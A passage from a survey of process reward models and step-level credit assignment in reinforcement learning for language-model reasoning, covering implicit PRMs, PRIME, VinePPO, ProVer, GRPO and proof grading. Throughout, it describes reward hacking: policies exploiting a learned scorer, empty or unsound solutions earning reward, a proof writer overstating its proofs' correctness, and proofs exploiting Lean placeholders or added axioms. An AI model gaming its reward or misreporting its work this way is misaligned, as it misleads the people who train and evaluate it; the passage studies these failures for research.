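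The same isn't true of the chance of success itself. Suppose μ chooses between two routes at random. Route X succeeds 80% of the time whatever the next step is. Route Y succeeds if μ takes the right second step and fails otherwise, and μ takes that step only 20% of the time. Before the first step, μ has a 50% chance of success.

| Route, with the best second step | Success estimates after each step | Sum of estimates | Sum of changes |
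|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on the sum of the estimates would choose X, although Y is better. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy trained on this kind of reward can lose at least a third of the maximum reward. This finding applies to Monte Carlo labels, such as Math-Shepherd's, when training sums them. The result on advantages supports the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues.

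### Reading step rewards from an outcome model

Estimating advantages directly requires many completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid them by changing how an outcome reward model calculates its score. An ordinary ORM adds a small classifier to a language model. Theirs remains a language model, and the reward for a solution y is a scaled log-ratio:

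$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model in training assigns to the solution, and the denominator is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually the same model before training. β sets the scale of r(y). Yuan and colleagues convert r(y) to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ and train with cross-entropy loss, using a single label per solution for whether the final answer is right. Training therefore raises the probability of solutions with right answers and lowers that of solutions with wrong ones, both relative to the reference model.

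A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every step has its own share of the reward:

$$r(y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Take a two-step solution with β = 1, and probabilities far larger than real ones to keep the numbers readable:

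| | Trained model | Reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | log 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | log 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Whole solution | 0.03 | 0.08 | log 0.375 = −0.98 |

The steps' shares add up to a total of −0.98, with step 2 accounting for most of the negative credit. The logistic function converts this total to 0.27, the model's estimated probability that the answer is right. The sum can just as easily run over tokens, so there is no need to decide where each step ends.

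Yuan and colleagues also show what the running total means. Up to step t, it equals

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

The running total at step t is a kind of average of the final rewards the model would give across all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. It gives extra weight to high rewards, so it lies between the plain average, which corresponds to a soft Monte Carlo label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. The share of step t is the change in the running total from step t−1 to step t.

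The equation holds for any two language models, even if they have learned nothing about mathematics. It guarantees that the step rewards agree with the model's own final rewards, but not that either is accurate, so the quality of the step rewards has to be tested by experiment.

Yuan and colleagues trained 8B models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then used them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. Averaged over three policies, the version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions chose correctly 50.4% of the time, and the version trained with a cross-entropy loss 48.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same problems reached 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much computation to build as the cross-entropy version. Further training on Monte Carlo step labels did not improve results, but those labels also come from final answers, so they may have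 added little new information.

These results are less impressive because the original Llama 3.1 8B, with no reward training, reached 45.8% when the team used its probabilities as the reward. Choosing finished solutions is also a weak test of step scores, as the comparisons with ProcessBench showed, so the experiment doesn't establish that a low share marks a wrong step. *AutoPSV* (2024) applies a related idea to an ordinary outcome-trained verifier, which scores each partial solution. A large enough drop in the score from one step to the next marks the first error.

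### Updating the scorer during training

Keeping an ordinary PRM up to date with a changing policy requires step labels for the policy's newest solutions. The log-ratio model needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning produces anyway. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this in PRIME, which starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the implicit PRM and a frozen reference. Each round has the following steps:

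1. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and an outcome check grades them.
2. A filter drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM and the reference model read the remaining answers, and their log-ratio gives each token a reward.
4. The implicit PRM trains on the same answers, with the outcome grades as labels.
5. The policy trains on the token rewards and the outcome grades together.

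With K answers to a problem, token t of answer i has the advantage

$$A_t^i=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{\,s-t}\left[r_\phi(y^i_s)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\right]+r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y^j)$$

The first part subtracts the other answers' average reward per token from each implicit reward, then adds up the results from this token to the end. The second part subtracts the other answers' average outcome from this answer's outcome r_o. If one of four answers is right, this part is +1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. Calculating the two parts separately avoids the numerical instability that mixing raw rewards of different sizes can cause.

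PRIME requires memory and computation for the extra models, but no additional completions. Cui and colleagues estimate that finding step values by sampling would take about ten times as many rollouts. They found that updating the implicit PRM during training was essential, and that starting it as a copy of the policy's initial model worked better than training it separately first. They also report that the policy learned faster than with outcome rewards alone.

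Fresh labels should help prevent the empty replies that ruined other runs. A reply like "Happy Birthday" fails the outcome check, so the next update lowers its implicit reward. The updates don't protect against bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, because it is labeled correct.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents by learning from pairs of attempts at the same task. Each action's reward is again a log-ratio, but the reference model is a recent version of the policy. The paper describes PRIME as limited to binary outcomes, although Cui and colleagues graded programs by the share of unit tests passed.

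### Completing the solution during training

Monte Carlo labels, described earlier as training data for PRMs, can also credit steps directly. In Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, the current policy finishes each training solution nine times from every step boundary. The share of right answers is the estimated value of that point, and a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it:

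$$\hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

If five of nine completions sampled from just before a step succeed, and eight of nine sampled from just after it succeed, every token in the step has an advantage of 0.33. The completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

This method replaces PPO's value model, which estimated values poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues computed near-exact values from 256 completions at each point, then tested how well both methods picked the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the value model did little better than chance. It also became less accurate later in a solution, where the text is less like what it was trained on. Estimates from completions became more accurate there, because less of the outcome was still undecided.

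A single estimate from nine completions is noisy. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the estimated advantage is 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23. But the errors are unbiased, so they average out over many solutions. Most steps had an advantage near zero, which means most of the signal comes from the few decisive steps.

On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the larger one. But it needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the larger one. Using nine completions instead of one or three made training faster overall.

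These policies wrote short solutions. A ten-step solution needs completions from ten points, including the start, and together they contain about as much text as 50 full solutions. For a solution with 100 steps of the same size, the completions contain roughly 90 times as much text, because there are ten times as many and each is longer on average. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) also warns that the computation required grows as answers lengthen.

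### Testing only the step that seems decisive

If few steps matter, most of those completions are wasted. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use an LLM judge to decide where to look. Their method, ProVer, applies to groups of attempts in which some succeed but fewer than half do:

1. The judge reads one successful attempt, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and proposes a segment of at most four turns that may have made the difference.
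2. The current policy continues the task eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the tokens inside it.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Jung and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each token in a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it do, the tokens inside the segment get 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25. The judge's assessment alone adds no credit, so a segment that only looks impressive should gain little.

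The test is lenient, though, because ProVer counts only positive differences. If a useless segment leaves the true success rate at 25%, it still has a 39% chance of earning a bonus by luck. The method therefore relies heavily on the judge to propose good segments.

Jung and colleagues trained policies with 2 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in a text simulator, online shopping, and question answering with search. The table gives average success rates on the three tasks.

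| Method | Source of additional credit | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | none | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| SPO-chain | continuations from fixed points | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| CriticSearch | LLM judge's verdict on each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | judge's proposal, then continuations | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row used as many additional attempts as ProVer, so a larger sample doesn't explain the gain. Choosing segments at random didn't work either. The 4B policy averaged 59.7% this way, and on the search task only 19.5% of random segments earned a bonus, compared with 62.5% of those the judge chose. The figures are averages over three evaluation runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

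For the 4B policy, ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO. Each update took about 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on the search task. The judge, a small commercial model, cost 4 to 11 cents per update, or at most about $11 for a run of 100 updates. A larger judge from the same family didn't produce better policies.

Continuing from the middle of a task also requires restoring the environment to that point. In mathematics, this only requires giving the model the text so far, and a simulator can save and reload its state. But an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't easily undo those actions.

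### The process reward inside GRPO

GiGPO, another method in Jung and colleagues' comparison, needs no additional attempts. It finds states that several attempts reached and compares what followed each choice made there. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* argues that ordinary GRPO does something similar whenever sampled answers begin with the same words.

Suppose four of eight answers begin by factoring an equation, in identical words, and three of them are right. The other four begin by squaring both sides, also in identical words, and one of them is right. The group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The opening that factors appears in three answers with +1 and one with −1, for an average of

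$$\frac{0.75-0.50}{0.50}=+0.5$$

The opening that squares both sides averages −0.5. GRPO thus reinforces the better opening and discourages the worse one, as if a PRM had scored each opening by the success rate of the answers that continue it. The four answers act as four Monte Carlo completions. The same arithmetic applies within each branch wherever some of the answers share further steps.

The paper reports that such overlaps are very common in practice, but the hidden process reward covers only the text before answers diverge. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, the average contains only its own outcome, so every remaining token gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers start differently, GRPO has no step-level information. The overlap must also be word for word, so two answers that express the same idea in different words don't count as overlapping.

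The chance that two answers share an opening falls quickly with the opening's length. If two answers have a 30% chance of matching at each step, they share their first three steps less than 3% of the time. The hidden PRM is therefore most informative about the first steps and least informative about late errors, such as one in step nine of a long calculation.

### Useful steps and sound steps

All these methods estimate how useful a step is, not whether it is sound, and sampling more completions doesn't change that. Suppose a policy solves the algebra problem from the first section 90% of the time from just before the false step about fractions and 98% of the time from just after it. With unlimited completions, VinePPO would measure the step's advantage as exactly +0.08 and reinforce it. An incorrect step can help, for example by ruling out an approach, and Cui and colleagues count this as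 a difficulty for step labels.

Outcomes on other problems give some evidence of whether a step is sound, since a policy that applies the false rule to every fraction will get wrong answers and lose reward. But it loses reward only when the rule gives a wrong answer, so it can still get full reward by learning to use the rule only on fractions like (x² − 9)/(x − 3), where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong.

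## Do process verifiers beat outcome checks in reinforcement learning?

The answer depends on what the step scores are compared with. Some studies compare a PRM with an ORM, which is also a learned model and can give high scores to wrong answers. Others remove a reliable outcome check and train on process scores alone. A third group keeps the check and adds process scores. A result from one kind of study is weak evidence about the others, since a PRM that beats an ORM may still do worse than a program that compares the final answer with a known one.

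Earlier sections described most of these studies. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), which is new here, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. The gains below are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over each study's benchmarks unless the table names one.

| Study | Policy | Reward tested | Baseline | Gain | Main weakness |
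|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | PRM | ORM | 2.3 on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH | old policy |
| Setlur and colleagues | 2B, 9B | progress and outcome | outcome only | over 6 | needs a separate prover |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5B, two 7B models | PRM alone | answer check | −0.3, 0.0, 1.8 | best checkpoints only |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B | PRM alone | answer check | −14.7, −1.0 | multiplies the step scores |
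| Rahman and colleagues | 7B | verdict after a written critique | answer check | 3.5 | one verdict per solution |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | share of steps that match a reference | answer check | 10.0 | single runs |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5B, two 7B models | PRM, plus a check on a tenth of the problems | answer check | 2.7, 5.0, 3.8 | nine problems supply most of the 5.0 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B | check, with a PRM when all answers fail | answer check | 3.0, 1.6 | weak baseline |
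| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B | check plus centered PRM scores | answer check | 4.1, −0.5 | no average gain at 7B |
| Tan and colleagues | 3B to 14B | check plus a judge's grade | answer check | 3.1 to 5.3 | judge sees a reference solution |

### Step scores against a learned outcome model

The first two rows are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with PPO and reached 84.1% on GSM8K with their PRM, compared with 81.8% with an ORM. On MATH the figures were 33.0% and 31.3%. *DeepSeekMath* also found that scoring steps with a learned reward model worked better than using one to score whole answers.

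In 2024, Setlur and colleagues reported a larger accuracy gain, of more than 6%, and said that their policies needed five to six times fewer samples to learn. They added their progress rewards to an outcome reward, so the result is partly a test of adding process scores to outcome scores, not of replacing one with the other.

An ORM is a weak opponent wherever a program can check the answer, so most later studies use an answer check as the baseline.

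### Step scores in place of the check

Cheng and colleagues trained three policies with PURE, which values a solution by its lowest step score. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report an average of 49.3 for the PRM alone and 48.3 for the outcome check alone. But the five benchmark scores they print for the PRM average 48.3, so at least one printed number is wrong and the two rewards may have tied. Of the other two policies, one shows a small gain for the PRM over the outcome check and the other shows a small loss.

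A tie is still a good result for a reward that uses no reference answers, but it depended on human labels for the PRM and on stopping in time. Every run with the PRM alone eventually collapsed, and the scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

Agrawal and colleagues used a different PRM and multiplied its step scores into one reward per solution. A 1.5B policy averaged 10.0% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for ordinary GRPO, while a 7B policy lost only one point. The team also scored solutions from a policy trained this way with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd. The solutions averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on the other, so the policy had mostly learned to produce solutions that one particular PRM scores highly. *PRPO* (2026), which describes a method for combining the two kinds of reward, suggests that low scores early in an answer can also cause training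 to fail by pushing the policy towards cutting its answers short.

Gadetsky and colleagues had more success. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 4% higher accuracy when trained with their unsupervised PRM than with an outcome check. Their PRM is about nine times the size of the model being trained.

The largest gain in the table comes from Palandye and colleagues, who scored steps with a program instead of a learned model. The program compared the policy's steps with the calculations shown in GSM8K's worked solutions. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The team trained the same small model with five mixtures of this reward and an ordinary answer check.

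| Weight on matching steps | Weight on the final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The dip at 10% is odd because a little process reward did worse than none. The team suggests that the two signals conflicted. But each row is a single training run, so the dip could also be chance. If chance can move a result by four or five points, the ten-point gap is less certain than it looks.

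The experiment shows what finer feedback might do if the scorer were hard to exploit. It is less informative about PRMs, because the reward requires a written solution to every problem, and a developer who has those solutions could also train the policy to imitate them.

According to the paper's abstract, process rewards led to more valid steps and to solutions closer to the reference length. The paper's results on 45 test questions suggest the opposite, and the process reward apparently improved the answers without improving the reasoning. Of the process-only policy's solutions, 22% were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only policy. The process-only solutions also differed more from the reference length (6.5 steps, compared with 3.6), and a smaller share of their steps matched the reference.

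### A verifier that beat the true answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier without reference answers and used it as the reward for a 7B policy. That policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for an identical policy trained on the true answers.

A 32B model produced the verifier's training data by checking each of 64,000 solutions 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote across these checks decided whether each step was correct. The verifier, a 14B model, then learned to write critiques that agreed with these votes. During reinforcement learning, its verdict on the whole solution was the only reward.

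The gain doesn't seem to come from lucky sampling. When the team averaged over 16 answers to each problem, the figures were 45.2% and 41.4%. The baseline wasn't unusually weak either. It averaged 49.4% on the five benchmarks that the two studies share, slightly above the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained from the same base model with outcome checks alone. A reward decided by coin flips left accuracy unchanged, so not just any reward would have helped.

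A more likely explanation is that the verifier passes on knowledge from a stronger model. The verifier is twice the size of the policy, and its labels came from a model more than four times the policy's size. The verifier can reject a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check has to accept. It can also separate good solutions from bad ones when every answer in a group is right.

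But the stronger model's labels were not enough by themselves. The team trained two more 14B verifiers on data from the same labelling method. One marked the steps without explanation, and the other gave only a verdict.

| Reward | Accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| True answers | 38.0% |
| Verdict only | 33.5% |
| Step marks and verdict | 34.0% |
| Written critique, step marks and verdict | 41.1% |

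Only the verifier that wrote out its reasoning beat the true answers as a training reward. On ProcessBench, which tests how well verifiers find errors, it scored 65.7, lower than the 67.5 of the verifier that marked steps without explanation. A developer choosing between them by that benchmark would have picked the worse training reward. Perhaps a written critique is harder for a policy to exploit as it changes during training, but the study doesn't test this.

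The step marks contributed less than the name *ScalePRM* suggests. Adding the share of correct steps to the reward made the policy worse. Using the marks to decide which steps the verdict should reinforce or discourage raised accuracy on the three benchmarks to 44.0%, but this rule needed an added penalty to keep the number of steps from growing. The main result therefore supports using a judge that reads the whole argument carefully more than it supports giving each step its own reward.

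This evidence also took a lot of compute to produce. Labelling took about a million verifications by the 32B model. Each training update then required 4,096 written critiques, whereas the baseline only required comparing 4,096 answers with an answer key.

### Adding step scores to the check

PURE's best-known result is a rise in average accuracy from 48.3% with the outcome check alone to 53.3% with both rewards. Most of that gain comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% (24 problems) to 82.5% (33 problems). The average over the other four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 46.0%.

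The results for the other two policies in the study are better evidence. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained four to five points on each of four benchmarks and nothing on the fifth, AIME 2024. The 1.5B policy gained 2.7 points on average. A benefit of about three points is therefore more believable than the headline figure of five. The mixed reward also used only a tenth of the baseline's reference answers.

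VeriGate uses a PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong. Its abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative gains. An increase from 15.1% to 27.7% on the AMC problems, a relative gain of 84%, dominates the average for the smaller policy. In percentage points, the 1.5B policy improved by 3.0 and the 7B policy by 1.6. Agrawal and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no PRM. It came within 1.2 points of VeriGate on average and beat it by 2.8 points on MATH-500.

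Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tested PROGRS, which centers the scores of wrong answers around zero. Their 1.5B policy averaged 35.6%, compared with 31.5% for the better of two policies trained with outcome checks alone. With a 7B policy, PROGRS averaged 42.1%, compared with 42.6% for outcome checks alone. PROGRS was ahead on three of the six benchmarks, including MATH-500, and nine points behind on AMC.

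The same study shows how much results depend on how a developer uses the PRM's scores. With four answers per problem, PROGRS reached 74.1% on MATH-500. Four other ways of using PRM scores reached between 60.9% and 65.7%. Ignoring the PRM gave 68.4%, better than all four, although that baseline sampled eight answers per problem. Compared with that baseline, a poor rule for using the scores could lose more (up to 7.5 points) than PROGRS gained (5.7 points).

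PRIME trained a policy faster than outcome rewards alone did. Cheng and colleagues list the published PRIME model at 48.9 on their five benchmarks, against 48.0 and 48.3 for two policies trained from the same base model with only outcome checks. This suggests that faster learning did not lead to a much better final model, though the comparison is rough because the training data differed.

The most consistent gains come from PAPO, which adds a judge's grade only for correct answers. Tan and colleagues tried it on five policies from two model families and improved 28 of 30 benchmark results, including some in science and programming. On olympiad problems, a 7B policy rewarded only for correct answers peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0%. With PAPO, it reached 51.3% and was still improving when training ended.

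PAPO's judge grades whole solutions rather than individual steps. It also has access to a reference solution, which contains far more information than the baseline's answer key and could explain part of the method's advantage.

In most of these experiments, as in *ScalePRM*, the scorer is larger than the policy. If the benefit comes from a stronger model's knowledge, it should shrink as the policy catches up. VeriGate and PROGRS fit this pattern, since both used 7B PRMs and gained less with 7B policies than with 1.5B ones. But PURE's 7B PRM helped the 7B policies more than the small one. PAPO's gain was also larger at 14B than at 3B, though its judge was still larger than the policy. A useful control would put the same effort into training the policy to imitate the stronger model's own solutions.

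### Why DeepSeek gave up on them

In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- The policy exploits a learned scorer. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

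DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. The report gives no figures from these experiments.

A year earlier, the same company's *DeepSeekMath* had found that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the whole answer. The two findings are compatible because *DeepSeekMath* compared a PRM with another learned model, while the later work compared it with rules that a policy can hardly exploit.

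The first reason still applies to any method that divides text into steps. PAPO and the main version of *ScalePRM* avoid the problem by giving each solution a single reward. The second reason is weaker now, because small verifiers that write critiques find errors far better than the PRMs of early 2025 did. Later work largely confirms the third reason when a PRM is used alone, but suggests that keeping the outcome check limits the damage.

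The largest policy in the table has 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has hundreds of billions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how they calculate rewards for their current reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell whether those rewards use step scores.

### Comparisons at an equal budget

Most studies compare policies after the same number of updates or with the same number of sampled answers, which leaves out the compute used for scoring. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this compute for Monte Carlo rewards calculated during training, as in VinePPO. They cut each answer at five points and had the policy finish it four times from each point.

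These completions made up 91% of all the text the policy generated. With the same amount of text, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates and the Monte Carlo version only 50. The ranking of the two methods for a 1.5B policy therefore depends on whether they are compared at equal numbers of updates or equal amounts of generated text.

| Held equal | Four completions per cut, compared with ordinary GRPO |
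|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points better |
| Training time | 7.8 points worse |
| Generated text | 14.3 points worse |

The loss is smaller at equal training time because the policy doesn't train on the completions, and generating text in large batches takes little time compared with training on it. Using one completion per cut instead of four reduced the loss at equal training time to 2.2 points. In another test with longer answers, the team gave four versions of the reward as much training time as ordinary GRPO. All four scored below ordinary GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

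VinePPO saved time compared with PPO, but its experiments started from policies already trained on the task. Singh and colleagues started from general instruction-tuned models and stopped early, after less than half an hour on one GPU in the main comparison. Ordinary GRPO was still improving quickly at that point, so missing updates meant losing a lot of progress. A longer run might favor the Monte Carlo reward more.

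A pretrained PRM needs a different amount of compute, because it only reads the solution. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on it. A 1.5B policy then needs about 12 billion operations for every token it writes and trains on, and a 7B PRM needs 14 billion to score that token, so adding the PRM more than doubles the compute. If the policy also has 7B parameters, the same PRM adds about a quarter.

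Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures for PROGRS don't fully count the PRM, but by this estimate PROGRS and its stronger baseline happened to use roughly equal compute. With a 1.5B policy, PROGRS sampled eight answers per problem and used a PRM, which comes to about 208 billion operations per token position, while the baseline sampled sixteen without a PRM, which comes to about 192 billion. PROGRS still won by 4.1 points. Doubling the baseline's samples from eight to sixteen had gained it less than one point, so using the PRM's share of compute for more samples would probably not have closed the gap.

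### How large a gain is convincing?

Many of the gains in the table are smaller than the differences that routine choices of training settings can produce. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate for a 0.6B model, ordinary GRPO improved by 1.9 points. For a 1.5B model, the same change lowered the score by about three points. A new method that beats an untuned baseline by two points may do so only because it learns at a better speed.

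The benchmarks are often small too. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points, which is VeriGate's entire gain on AIME with the 7B policy. OlympiadBench has 674 problems in the version that Tan and colleagues used, yet it usually gets no more weight than AIME when scores are averaged across benchmarks.

Repeated training runs would show how much of a gain is due to chance, but they take a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues used up to 60 runs per method to measure effects of about one point. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report averages over ten runs, but these are evaluation runs according to a caption, so they may not show how much the result would change if the team retrained the policy.

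Choosing the best checkpoint also raises doubt about the results. Cheng and colleagues saved ten checkpoints for each of the two mathematics models and reported the best, which favors whichever method is less stable. If the scores of one method's checkpoints have a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above its average. With a standard deviation of one point, the advantage is only about 1.5 points.

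Results from different teams are even harder to compare. PROF, which uses PRM scores only to select training samples, reached 30.0% on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems. PROGRS reached 22.4% from the same 1.5B base model, but it beat PROF on the other four benchmarks that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compared. The MinervaMath gap of almost eight points is larger than nearly every gain in the table, and much of it may come from differences in training recipes.

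By these standards, PAPO has the strongest evidence, because it improves every policy by more than three points on average and its gains appear on large benchmarks as well as small ones. The case for giving each step its own score is weaker.

### Where step scores helped

Process scores can help most when the outcome check gives every answer in a group the same reward, which is common early in training. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5B policy failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and still did at 39.9% after one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO.

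Their experiments with this policy separate the effect of limiting the PRM to such problems from the effect of scoring steps individually.

| Use of the PRM | On all problems | Only when every answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| One score per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%, better than both versions in the middle column but worse than both in the last. When the outcome check took precedence wherever it applied, crediting individual steps added only 1.1 points.

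The team also trained the policy on problems far beyond its ability, which it still failed after a full pass of GRPO. The share of right answers stayed close to zero whether training used the outcome check, the PRM alone or VeriGate. Process scores probably help most on problems that the policy can almost solve.

PAPO's grades still separate the answers in a group when all of them are right. They also improved one baseline, DAPO, by 5.2 points. DAPO is a version of GRPO that discards groups in which all answers have the same outcome and samples new ones, so the gain suggests that the grades also help in groups with both right and wrong answers.

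PRMs can also help when reference answers are scarce, as PURE's mixed reward suggests. When answers are plentiful and the policy often succeeds, a PRM adds less, and a developer can deal with uninformative groups with less computation, by choosing better problems. Singh and colleagues had a small model predict the policy's chance of success on each problem, and trained mostly on problems where that chance was near one half. With the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a 0.6B policy and 0.8 for a 1.5B one, without scoring steps. The method mostly sped up learning, however. When training of the 0.6B policy continued for twice as long, the lead shrank to half a point.

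## What do step verifiers add in proofs and in long agent tasks?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with known answers. A proof has no final answer to check, because the question already states the conclusion and the whole task is to write the argument. An agent usually gets a success signal, but it may come only after fifty actions. A step verifier therefore has to replace the outcome check in proofs but can supplement it in agent tasks.

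### Grading proofs in ordinary language

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them. The grader lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grader's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and an expert's.

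The grader can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason, such as an error in the second line when the proof fails in the fourth. The team therefore had experts rate the grader's critiques and trained a meta-verifier to do the same, checking whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the grade. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a baseless critique earns nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may only reflect the grader learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

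The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Its reward, for a response in the required format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

R_proof is the grade the grader gives the proof. R_self is high when the writer's own grade is close to the grader's and the meta-verifier rates its self-critique highly. If the grader and the writer both give a proof 0.5, and the writer's critique is good, the writer earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the writer instead claims the proof is perfect, it earns at most 0.50. When a proof has a fatal flaw, the writer earns up to 0.24 for admitting the flaw and 0 for claiming the proof is perfect.

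As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the team alternated between training the grader and training the writer. To label new proofs, they generated several critiques of each one and had the meta-verifier check every critique that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed critiques supported, or 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It keeps the grader's training data up to date, which the PURE paper recommended but did not try. But if all the critiques miss the same mistake, the flawed proof enters the training data with a grade of 1.

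For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90.

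The critiques address individual steps, but the grade is for the whole proof, and GRPO applies it to every token. In this respect DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to PAPO, which also gives each solution one grade, than to a PRM. Its results show that a policy can learn to write proofs from a learned grader without an answer key, but not whether separate credit for each step would help. The results on *Hard2Verify* also showed that locating the faulty step is harder than grading the whole solution.

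### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean needs no learned grader. The author writes the theorem as a precise formula and the proof as a series of commands, each of which reduces the goal to simpler ones until none remain. Lean turns these commands into a full record of the inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference applies a permitted rule to established facts. Kamoi and colleagues used formal tools to label training data for a PRM, but such a tool can also serve as the step verifier itself.

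In Lean, a model could not use the false rule about fractions from the algebra example, because no proof of that rule exists. The model, or one of Lean's automated commands, would have to factor the numerator and cancel, using the fact that x ≠ 3.

Lean reports where a command fails, which gives the policy exact feedback on that step. A step that passes is sound but may still be unhelpful, like squaring both sides in the same example. A training program also has to reject proofs that add new axioms or that use the placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Both are legitimate features of the language, but a policy could exploit them.

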